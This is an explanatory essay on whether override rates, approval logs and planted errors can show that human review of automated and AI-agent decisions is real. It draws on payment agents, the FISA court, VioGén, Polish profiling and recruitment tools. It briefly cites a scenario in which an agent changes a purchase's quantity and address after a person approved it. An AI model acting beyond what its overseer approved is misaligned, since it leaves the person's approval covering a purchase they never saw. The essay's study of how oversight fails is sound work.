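# Override Rates and Planted Errors as Evidence That Human Review Is Real

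## What a reviewer's record shows and why it is disputed

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes something and a person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal before it takes effect. Welfare offices, hospitals, police forces and banks use forms of it. People in the software trade call the reviewer a "human in the loop", while lawyers and regulators more often speak of human oversight. The role now falls to many people who never thought of themselves as supervisors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers design AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one) to ask their users for approval as they work, which makes the users overseers as well.

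These approvals usually leave a log, which is the obvious place to look when somebody later asks whether the review was real. The log often shows that the reviewer almost never disagreed, which could be because the system was reliable or because the reviewer had stopped reading.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, and proposes an amount to pay and a bank account to send it to. A clerk in the accounts department must approve each payment before any money moves. Over one quarter the agent proposes 10,000 payments, and the log shows that the clerk stopped 100 and approved the other 9,900.

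The company is invented, but businesses already buy similar systems. Microsoft's business-management software, Business Central, offers a Payables Agent that extracts data from supplier invoices and drafts purchase invoices for a person to review and approve. The agent also stops to ask when it cannot identify a supplier, and it needs a person's consent to create a new supplier record. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that people there must sign off on transactions that the company's internal agents initiate.

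### What the log holds and what it lacks

Each line of the clerk's log has a proposal, a verdict and a time. The lines for the 100 stopped payments also have a reason, because the software prompts the clerk for one when they press "reject". All four entries need careful reading.

The proposal in the log may differ from the one on the clerk's screen. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, raises the quantity and changes the shipping address. The approval on file is now attached to a purchase that nobody approved, so Tsipursky wants the record to include the version the employee saw.

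Not every verdict comes from a person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a list of the fields that its agent software records for each decision on whether the agent may use a tool. They include a timestamp, the tool's name, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which may be a user, a configuration setting or a "hook" (a script that runs automatically). Counting every "accept" as human review would therefore include some decisions that no person made.

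Approval times help a little. A quarter has about 63 working days, so the clerk faces some 160 proposals a day, or one every three minutes if she does nothing else for eight hours. If she approved forty within a minute, it would be hard to believe she had read them. A three-minute gap proves much less, since she may have spent it reading the invoice or talking on the telephone. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, notes that frequent clicks may be pure routine and that a pause without clicks may be careful thought.

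The reasons in the log would be more informative if they covered approvals too. The *Human review* guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and also to log review decisions with the considerations behind them. The remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The clerk's log has no reasons or considerations for the 9,900 payments she let through, which make up 99 per cent of her work.

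The larger gap is that the log records the clerk's opinion of each proposed payment but not whether the proposal was right. If she approved a duplicate invoice in the second week, its entry looks the same as those for the valid invoices around it. Microsoft's product keeps a fuller record than most, giving customers a timeline of the key steps that the agent and people took on each task. But even a complete history of those steps would not show whether the company owed the money.

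Auditors knew about this difficulty long before AI agents existed. *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), issued by the staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors in the United States, warns that checking for a sign-off on a manager's review of company accounts provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. It also warns that an auditor whose other tests find no errors in the accounts may not infer that the review is effective, and has to test the review itself.

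For payments, someone could in principle fill in the missing column by tracing each invoice to the order, the delivery note and the supplier's own books to establish whether the payment was due. Many other decisions can't be checked this way. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), on approving coding agents' actions, treats "is this too risky to run?" as a subjective judgment on which reviewers often differ, and contrasts it with banking fraud, where the facts eventually come out. Supplier payments are therefore an easy case, and if the log cannot settle the question there, it is very unlikely to settle it for parole or hiring.

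Even in the easy case, the company learns about the clerk's mistaken stops fairly quickly but about her mistaken approvals slowly or never. A supplier whose payment she wrongly stopped will soon call, while one who was paid twice may keep quiet. To find the mistaken approvals, the company would have to go back through the 9,900 payments she approved.

### The terms

Suppose the company does go back and hires auditors to trace all 10,000 proposals. They find that 200 were wrong: some duplicates, some wrong amounts, and a few payments to a fraudster's account. Of the 100 payments the clerk stopped, 80 were wrong and 20 were correct.

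An *override* is a reviewer's rejection or change of what the system proposed, so a clerk who corrects an amount and then pays has also overridden the system. The *override rate* is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer overrides, which here is 100 in 10,000, or 1 per cent. It is the only rate in this example that the company could calculate from the log without the auditors.

The *system error rate* is the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, here 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer overrides. The clerk overrode 80 of the 200, a detection rate of 40 per cent, and the other 120 wrong payments went out with her approval. Most people mean the detection rate when they ask whether a reviewer is any good, but a reviewer could reach 100 per cent by stopping everything, so one also needs the *false override rate*.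 This is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer overrides, here 20 in 9,800, or about 0.2 per cent. *Override accuracy* is the share of overrides in which the reviewer was right, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent.

If the auditors had instead found only 80 wrong proposals in the whole quarter, and the clerk had stopped all of them along with the same 20 good ones, her detection rate would be 100 per cent. The log would be identical, with the same 1 per cent override rate and the same 80 per cent override accuracy. The override rate depends on how often the system errs, how often the reviewer notices, and how often she stops a good proposal by mistake, so a single figure cannot separate the three.

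The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists the two main quantities, "error detection rate" and "override frequency", as separate examples of what an institution might measure. Override frequency is trivial to compute, but calculating an error detection rate requires somebody to know which proposals were wrong.

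A *planted error*, or seeded error, is a case that an organisation knows is wrong and deliberately puts in the reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The company might add 50 false invoices to the 10,000, each with a fault that its auditors chose, and count how many the clerk stops. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts stored pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images a screener is inspecting.

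*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Rubber-stamping* is approving a proposal without weighing whether it is right. Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping, and time pressure is another. The clerk may distrust the agent thoroughly and still have 160 invoices to clear by five o'clock. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related condition, "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

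### Why anyone needs to know

Human review is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service AI agent, while the model's usage charges made up 20 to 25 per cent. An organisation paying for such a system would want to know whether its reviewers prevent harm or only sign off on the AI's output.

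Companies present human review to customers as a selling point. Microsoft, for example, lists "Human Oversight" among the features of its Payables Agent. The industry analyst Fern Halper told TechTarget that many organisations use "human-in-the-loop" as a reassuring phrase without defining what the human is to do, and that reasoning about the work is very different from clicking "approved". Some firms are already reducing the number of approvals. According to PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, payments executives expect software to take over routine approvals while people handle the exceptions, with the company answerable for the result either way. These firms have to decide which approvals they can drop, and a log with few overrides can look like a good reason to drop them.

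The review step matters even more in law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on jobs, credit or school places, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the Act as requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 obliges the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Supplier payments are not among the high-risk uses, but logs from hiring and credit systems have the same columns as payment logs and lack the same one.

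UK data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, and the quality of human review can determine whether a decision legally counts as solely automated. The ICO warns that if review is not meaningful, because of automation bias or because the reviewer cannot interpret the outputs, people may be unable to exercise that right and the organisation may be in breach. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes a similar view: if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person makes the final decision.

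The record is also disputed because it affects who gets blamed. Suppose that one of the 120 wrong payments went to a fraudster and the money is gone. The log shows that the clerk approved it. Her employer can argue that she failed to do her job, she can argue that nobody could have checked 160 invoices a day, and the software company can argue that it sold a tool for drafting payments and left the decision to a person. Each argument depends on whether the review was real. The EDPS observes that after a failure, people often blame the individual at the controls and overlook the faults in design, procedure and workload that led to it. European law offers little help with proof because the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that would have adapted civil procedure to the problems of AI evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027 contracts, if anything,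 will settle whether a human fallback is real.

### Four answers

There is no agreed good value for the override rate, or even agreement on whether more overrides are better than fewer. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) tells those who verify oversight to check how often reviewers reject or correct the system, but cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign. The EDPS goes further in its checklist, treating a system that needs frequent human intervention as deficient and not fit for use. Yet when it discusses a police tool whose recommendations officers nearly always followed, it allows that high agreement "may reflect trust in the tool" but doubts whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. People interpret the clerk's 1 per cent in four different ways.

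Some take a low override rate as evidence that the agent is reliable, because a competent clerk has little to stop when the agent makes few mistakes. Others take it as evidence of rubber-stamping, because people who watch a machine succeed thousands of times stop checking it, and the wrong payments go through with the rest. A third group holds that the rate cannot distinguish a clerk who checks from one who doesn't, and that the company can find out which it employs only by planting errors in her queue and counting how many she catches. A fourth group would judge the review by whether the clerk had the time, information, authority and motive to say no.

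## The case that a low override rate shows a reliable system

People who see the clerk's 1 per cent override rate as good news can argue that a high rate would be a bad sign. If she overrode 20 per cent of the payments, either the agent would be getting many of them wrong or she would be blocking good ones. The EDPS also counts frequent intervention against a system.

Even if a low override rate shows that the system is reliable, the clerk's job can still be worthwhile. A clerk who stops one fraudulent transfer of £200,000 in a year has probably covered her salary, even if she approved everything else. Wei You Pan, writing in The Business Times, wants banks to find out whether their human checkpoints reduce risk, but he accepts that a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be necessary for audit or accountability, as long as the bank can explain which risk it controls.

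### Overrides that make decisions worse

Suppose the company's directors dislike the 1 per cent override rate and order the clerk to stop at least 5 per cent of payments. She has already stopped the 100 that looked wrong to her, so she must stop another 400 of the 9,900 she would have approved. Only 120 of those 9,900 are wrong, and she doesn't know which. If she picks at random, she will catch about five of them and hold up about 395 valid payments. Her override rate will rise fivefold, but her detection rate will rise only from 40 per cent to a little over 42. The order might make her read more carefully and catch more errors than random picking would, but she could also meet the quota without reading anything.

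People also reject good advice even when no quota requires them to. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can err. In the studies it summarises, users knowingly gave up accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output, and participants in one experiment overrode highly reliable predictions. Some people preferred human judgment even when the evidence clearly favoured the algorithm. Experts given a statistical model's prediction may do better than they would alone, but they still tend to do worse than the model.

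Overrides can also affect groups unequally. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, as De-Arteaga and colleagues report it, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This was one reason the racial gap in incarceration grew after the risk scores were introduced. The gap does not by itself show that the judges' decisions were less accurate, but it is a drawback that people overlook if they simply call for more human disagreement.

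Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of how a student will perform, how much a shop will sell, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can know these outcomes in advance, and people are poor at guessing them. The fear that overrides do more harm than good is therefore much better founded for bail decisions than for invoices, where a clerk can check whether the goods arrived.

### Corrections that the final verdict leaves out

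A second defence of the low rate is that reviewers make many of their corrections before they give a verdict. The best-documented example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews proposals from government lawyers rather than software. Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on requests for wiretaps and searches in intelligence cases. Its eleven judges normally hear only from the government.

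Clarke's *Stanford Law Review* essay, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, reports that federal agencies made 33,900 requests to the court between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97 per cent. In 2013 the court denied none of 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance and modified 34, according to Lin (2015) in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*. Many critics took such figures as proof that the judges approved whatever they received.

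Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, describes its review process in *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*, a reply to questions from senators. The government must normally submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. One of the court's attorneys checks the proposal against the statute, often telephones the government with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that lists any weaknesses. The attorney then tells the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can add facts, amend the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The 99 per cent figure counted only the final applications.

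Walton (2013) told the senators in October that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted to the court from July to September of that year ended with substantive changes, either to the information the government had supplied or to the powers the court granted, as a result of the court's inquiries or actions. The count excluded typographical corrections. Walton believed that the three months were typical, but he warned that the court and the government mostly deal with each other informally, and that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call".

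The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the numbers of applications granted, modified and denied each year, as the law has required since 2015. The Department of Justice (2026) compared this count with its own for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that sought electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, about 3 per cent. Of the 257 *proposed* applications for surveillance or searches, it granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so 39 per cent were modified or denied at least in part. There were also three applications for business records. The court modified all three by the count of proposed applications and none by the count of final applications.

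Clarke argues that even a diligent court would approve nearly everything. An application takes time and puts the agency's reputation at risk, and agencies that have filed tens of thousands of them know what the judges will accept, so they have little reason to file one that will fail. He finds the same pattern in criminal wiretaps, where judges approved 99.93 per cent of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012, though he concedes that someone could call those judges rubber stamps too. He concludes that the approval rate is no evidence of neglect, and that the public should care about what the court approves, not how often. By the same reasoning, a high approval rate doesn't show that the court is diligent.

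The modification figures also need caution. Lin points out that critics can still object that 76 per cent of applications went through unchanged. Not every change is a correction, because a judge may only shorten an authorisation or require the government to report back on how it used its powers. According to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a tally by the privacy group EPIC, the court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012 and only 4 of 170 in 2014. The government's drafting is unlikely to have improved that much in two years.

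The same undercount could easily occur in the accounts department. If the clerk tells the agent that it has matched an invoice to the wrong order, then approves the corrected draft, a log of final verdicts shows one approval and no override. A company that wants credit for this work has to keep the first drafts and count the changes made to them. That count would show the clerk's corrections, but it would also show the agent's errors. If 39 per cent of its first drafts needed changing, nobody could cite the low final rate as proof that the agent seldom errs. Corrections before approval and a reliable agent are competing explanations for a low override rate, and an organisation that uses both should say which one explains its own figures.

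### Workers who noticed a faulty tool

A defender of low override rates also has to show that people who usually follow a machine's advice can notice its errors. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

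Some time after the launch, the county learned that live database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores that workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Deliberately showing workers wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical. The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the launch, and exclude those that the law required the county to investigate.

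The workers used the tool. Among cases whose recalculated score would have earned the mandatory label, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it. But they did not follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent on almost 60 per cent of the cases whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Cases that deserved the mandatory label had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who visited the families in that 11-to-15 band accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, against 15 per cent of the rest, which suggests that the workers who sent the cases on had judged well.

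The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory labels and 43 per cent of those applied by mistake, so most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. "Mistaken" here means only that the model would have given a lower score with the right inputs, and some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

The Allegheny findings are good evidence that reviewers can correct a machine, but weaker evidence that they can do so when corrections are rare. Workers there declined about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. This doesn't show how someone behaves after approving 99 of every 100 proposals.

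The setting also favoured the workers. They had the caller's account and direct access to the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the tool gave them only a score, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but their study of past decisions could not test each one separately. The researchers leave open whether workers hired after the launch would do as well.

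### Measuring the system without its reviewers

Reading a low override rate as a sign of reliability assumes that the system is accurate and that someone established this without relying on the reviewers' verdicts. Otherwise the argument is circular. If the company counts every approved proposal as correct, the agent's error rate according to the clerk's log is at most 1 per cent, but the auditors found 2 per cent. If she had approved all 10,000 payments without reading them, the log would show no errors by the agent.

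The FBI's accuracy procedure for surveillance court applications, in place since 2001, requires agents to keep documents supporting every factual statement and a supervisor to sign off on the file. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all of the other 25. The Justice Department then told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications.

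The department considered only four of the 209 errors material, and the auditors did not judge materiality themselves, so the audit does not show that the court should have refused the applications. It does show that the judges' approval and the supervisors' signatures had not established that the facts were correct. The court relies on the government's declaration that the facts are correct. The court's attorneys can ask for more information, but they have little reason to ask when an application looks complete despite an error.

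For supplier payments, it would be enough to trace a sample of the agent's proposals, as long as the sample includes some the clerk approved and the person tracing them has not seen her verdicts. The sample has to come from live work. Allegheny's developers trained their model on records from 2010 to 2014, but the database fault arose in the live system, so a test on old records would probably have missed it.

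If such a check found that the agent was wrong once in a thousand payments, the company could fairly say that it should expect an override rate near 0.1 per cent. But the check would have shown on its own that the agent was reliable, and a clerk who never opened an invoice would have an override rate of zero, only a tenth of a percentage point lower.

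## The case that a low override rate shows rubber-stamping

People who distrust the clerk's record point out that the auditors found errors in 2 per cent of the agent's proposals, while she overrode only 1 per cent. Even if all 100 of her overrides were right, she caught only 100 of the 200 errors and approved the rest. For any reviewer, the detection rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate. A reviewer who overrides far less often than the system errs is therefore missing most of the errors, whatever the reason.

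Critics who allege rubber-stamping argue that the system makes errors, that reviewers almost never disagree with it, and that the reviewers must therefore have stopped looking. Like those who defend a low override rate, these critics need an error rate that does not depend on the reviewers' verdicts and a count of disagreements that includes corrections made before the final verdict. To show that reviewers have stopped looking, they also need evidence about the reviewers themselves, such as the very short review times cited by lawyers suing American health insurers, because reviewers who study a case may still miss an error or notice it and let it through.

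### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner will attack her again. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes the procedure. An officer goes through an online form with the woman and marks each of 39 items as present or absent, such as whether the man has used a weapon or whether she depends on him for money. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home.

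Officers can raise the risk level by hand if they see a greater danger, but they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Many people who quote that figure seem not to realise that it dates from 2014 or earlier. The EDPS attributes it to an external audit, Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), which takes it from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave much the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), so they evidently still thought it accurate.

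The software has changed since then. A March 2019 revision added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise the level automatically. The government introduced a successor, VioGén-2, in October 2024 and a new police protocol in July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. The new model abolishes the lowest risk level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. A fresh count is needed before the 95 per cent rate can be applied to the current system.

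Even for the old system, the 95 per cent figure includes both officers who agreed after thinking about the score and officers who accepted it without thinking. AlgorithmWatch describes only upward changes. If officers could not lower a score, the figure also includes those who thought it overstated the danger. Officers also influence the score before they see it, because they fill in the form.

AlgorithmWatch adds that some officers rely on the result blindly. It describes the case of a psychologist in Castellón who went to the police in February 2018 to report threats by her husband, some of which she had recorded on her phone. The officer's report rated the risk as low, and a judge who relied partly on that rating refused to bar the man from seeing their two daughters. Seven months later he killed the girls. The woman's lawyer says that the VioGén forms did not properly cover danger to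 children until after this case, which is the kind of gap that human review should fill. Still, a single case chosen for its outcome cannot show how officers handled other cases.

### Polish advisers who disagreed and said nothing

The Polish record is more informative, because the ministry counted the corrections and researchers later asked the staff about them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". People in the second profile could get most kinds of help, including training and subsidised work, while those in the third had no right to most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) reconstructed the tool in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), using leaked documents and material that the Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, obtained after winning a court case.

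An adviser interviewed the applicant and entered the answers to 16 questions. The software combined them with eight items already on file, such as age and education, and proposed a profile. The adviser could change the profile but had to enter a justification in the system.

In the first half-year, staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the proposed profiles. More than half of the advisers, 51.7 per cent, did not change a single one, and in 32 per cent of the job centres nobody did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common in later years. In 2019 they surveyed one adviser at each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong to them:

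| When the proposed profile seemed wrong, the adviser... | Share of advisers |
|---|---|
| always corrected it | 18% |
| usually corrected it | 40% |
| corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| usually left it alone | 24% |
| never corrected it | 9% |

A third of the advisers usually or always approved profiles that they believed were wrong. This is much stronger evidence against the review than the 99.4 per cent figure. These advisers had looked at the result and disagreed with it but approved it anyway, so telling them to read more carefully would not have helped.

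Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm yet reluctant to override it, partly because of government policy and the way the offices worked. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, adds professional and technological factors. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The override rate in such an office mostly reflects the manager's instructions.

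Staff also found ways around the algorithm without openly correcting it. In the 2019 survey, 82 per cent of advisers reworded the questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61 per cent found in at least half that the applicant's answer fitted none of the options on the screen. An adviser who thought an applicant belonged in the second profile could have chosen the answers that led to it. The count of overrides would not include this, just as the count of denials by the American surveillance court left out the changes its attorneys obtained to draft applications.

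### Recruiters who glanced at the red scores

The ICO looked more directly at how reviewers behave in its 2026 findings on recruitment, published in *Meaningful human involvement*. The findings concern tools that score job candidates on their test results and written answers. Hiring managers see the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick who goes through. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice using these tools to make solely automated decisions, although most had told it that the tools only supported decisions because a manager made the final choice.

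In one ICO case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamping, even though a person clicked the button each time.

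The same manager may read the green applications very carefully and turn down a third of them. The overall override rate could then look healthy even if nobody checks the red scores. Mistakes among the red candidates are also the least likely to surface, because rejected applicants seldom learn that their answers were good and went unread. An override rate for recruitment therefore means little unless the employer calculates it separately for each band of scores.

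The ICO found that practice was inconsistent and does not claim that every employer works like this. It describes an acceptable version in which the recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, weighs them with other material such as CVs, and then decides. It also cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely, with no human reviewer.

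### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the usual explanation for agreement of this kind. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two types of mistake it produces. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. A commission error is following the system's advice when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. The clerk makes an omission error if she lets a duplicate invoice through because the agent did not flag it. She makes a commission error if she approves the agent's proposal to pay a new bank account even though the invoice in front of her shows the old one.

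The EDPS gives several reasons why people behave this way. They credit the system with expertise, especially when it works with data they do not feel qualified to judge. Once a computer has offered an answer, they tend not to look for information that contradicts it, and time pressure makes this worse. Some also fear overriding a recommendation that later turns out to be right. Green adds that automating part of a job can weaken the skills people need for the rest and make them feel less responsible for the result.

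In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic difficulty, in a passage the EDPS quotes at length. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer's task is too fast or complicated to follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. This applies more to someone reviewing a credit model with hundreds of inputs than to the clerk, who can compare an invoice with an order. The clerk's difficulty is that the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, so her checks almost always turn out to be unnecessary.

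### What reviewers do with wrong suggestions

Experimenters know which suggestions are wrong, so they can show that people defer to bad advice. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, summarised by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. An AI system suggested a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced radiologists and beginners.

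The EDPS does not say how far accuracy fell, but the size of the drop alone would not show how many mistakes the AI caused. Radiologists might have misread some of the mammograms the AI got wrong even without it. Finding out how many mistakes it caused requires comparing these readings with readings of the same images done without the AI. The mammography result is good evidence that skilled people don't reliably catch a machine's errors, but it does not show that they would do better without the machine.

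Giving reviewers an explanation of the output is a common remedy for rubber-stamping, but it can backfire. The EDPS also describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some cases came with a machine-learning system's recommendation and an explanation. Clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and its explanation was limited but easy to understand. A plausible reason is that a simple explanation makes people feel that they have checked the recommendation.

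A 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Although an unfair recommendation is not a mistake in the way a misread mammogram is, people who review recommendations properly should agree more often with good ones than with bad ones. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County did agree less often with mistaken scores, at least when the scores were too low, but the professionals in the European study apparently made no such distinction.

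Researchers who observed London police using live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watch list, could also check whether the computer's matches were correct. Green reports that the officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, so at least two-thirds of the matches they believed must have been wrong. This is better evidence than the VioGén figure, but it doesn't show how often the officers disagreed with the computer. They could have rejected many matches and still have believed mostly false ones.

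### Whether the reviewers' agreement was earned

Defenders of a low override rate would reply that the Spanish and Polish reviewers agreed with the scores because the scores were good. The cases differ greatly in how much independent evidence there is that the scores were wrong.

For VioGén, some of this evidence comes from its own developers. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by the team of Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system, which put its "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen case of repeated violence higher than a randomly chosen case without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. VioGén therefore ranked roughly a fifth to a third of such pairs in the wrong order. Eticas points out that most research on VioGén comes from people who helped to develop it, so these figures are unlikely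 to understate its accuracy. Since 2018 Eticas has several times offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside. According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officials welcomed the idea but did not act on it, and Eticas had to reverse-engineer the system from outside.

The outcomes look worse but are harder to interpret. The New York Times reported that about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk said they had been harmed again. A low score means that further violence is less likely, so some women with low scores would suffer it even if every score were sound. The percentages are therefore not error rates, and judging the scores would require the corresponding figures for women at medium and high risk.

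The same investigation found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women, or 56 per cent, had received negligible or low scores. The meaning of that figure depends on how many of all the women assessed got such scores. If 90 per cent did, the tool would have separated the more dangerous cases to some extent. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised VioGén from the beginning, argues for judging it on new assaults because killings are too rare. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist at the University of Manchester who has compared such tools, calls VioGén one of the best available. VioGén makes mistakes, as its developers would admit, but nobody has counted the cases in which an officer had good grounds to raise a score and left it alone. Without that count, the 95 per cent is a reason to investigate but does not prove rubber-stamping.

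The Polish tool has a much weaker defence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that its designers had used a statistical model meant for hidden traits, such as mathematical ability, that cause people's answers on a test. Applied to the unemployed, the model implied that a hidden "distance from the labour market" caused people's age, education and place of residence. The designers also ignored measurement error when they drew the lines between profiles, so the tool could easily put someone near a line in the wrong group. They never properly tested whether the tool measured what it was supposed to measure.

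Staff had corrected 0.58 per cent of the profiles. In its documents, the ministry argued that the tool worked because job-centre staff did not object to it en masse, and it proposed treating corrections as the sign of a wrong result. This is the circular argument from the previous section, made by a government about the rights of unemployed people. Yet the same documents show that the ministry knew staff were avoiding corrections, and it later added a list of ready-made justifications to encourage staff to make them. The staff's agreement was clearly not a sign of satisfaction. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the government's own evaluation later found that 44 per cent of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

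Even so, the Polish tool has no measured error rate and may never have one, because nobody can observe "employment potential" and so no auditor could count the wrong profiles. We can only assume an error rate and work out what the low correction rate would then imply. If the tool had put just 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, staff who corrected 0.58 per cent of profiles would have fixed fewer than 12 per cent of the errors, even if every correction was right. Given the tool's design, 5 per cent seems generous to the tool.

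The ICO gives no override rate and no evidence that the recruitment scores were wrong, but it needs neither for its purpose. Under UK law, the test is whether a person with the authority and competence to change the decision actually considered it before it took effect. A manager who rejects candidates scored red at a glance fails that test even if every red score was deserved. Employers can't meet the test by showing that their tool is accurate, though accuracy matters very much to the candidates.

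### Green's argument that oversight rules give false assurance

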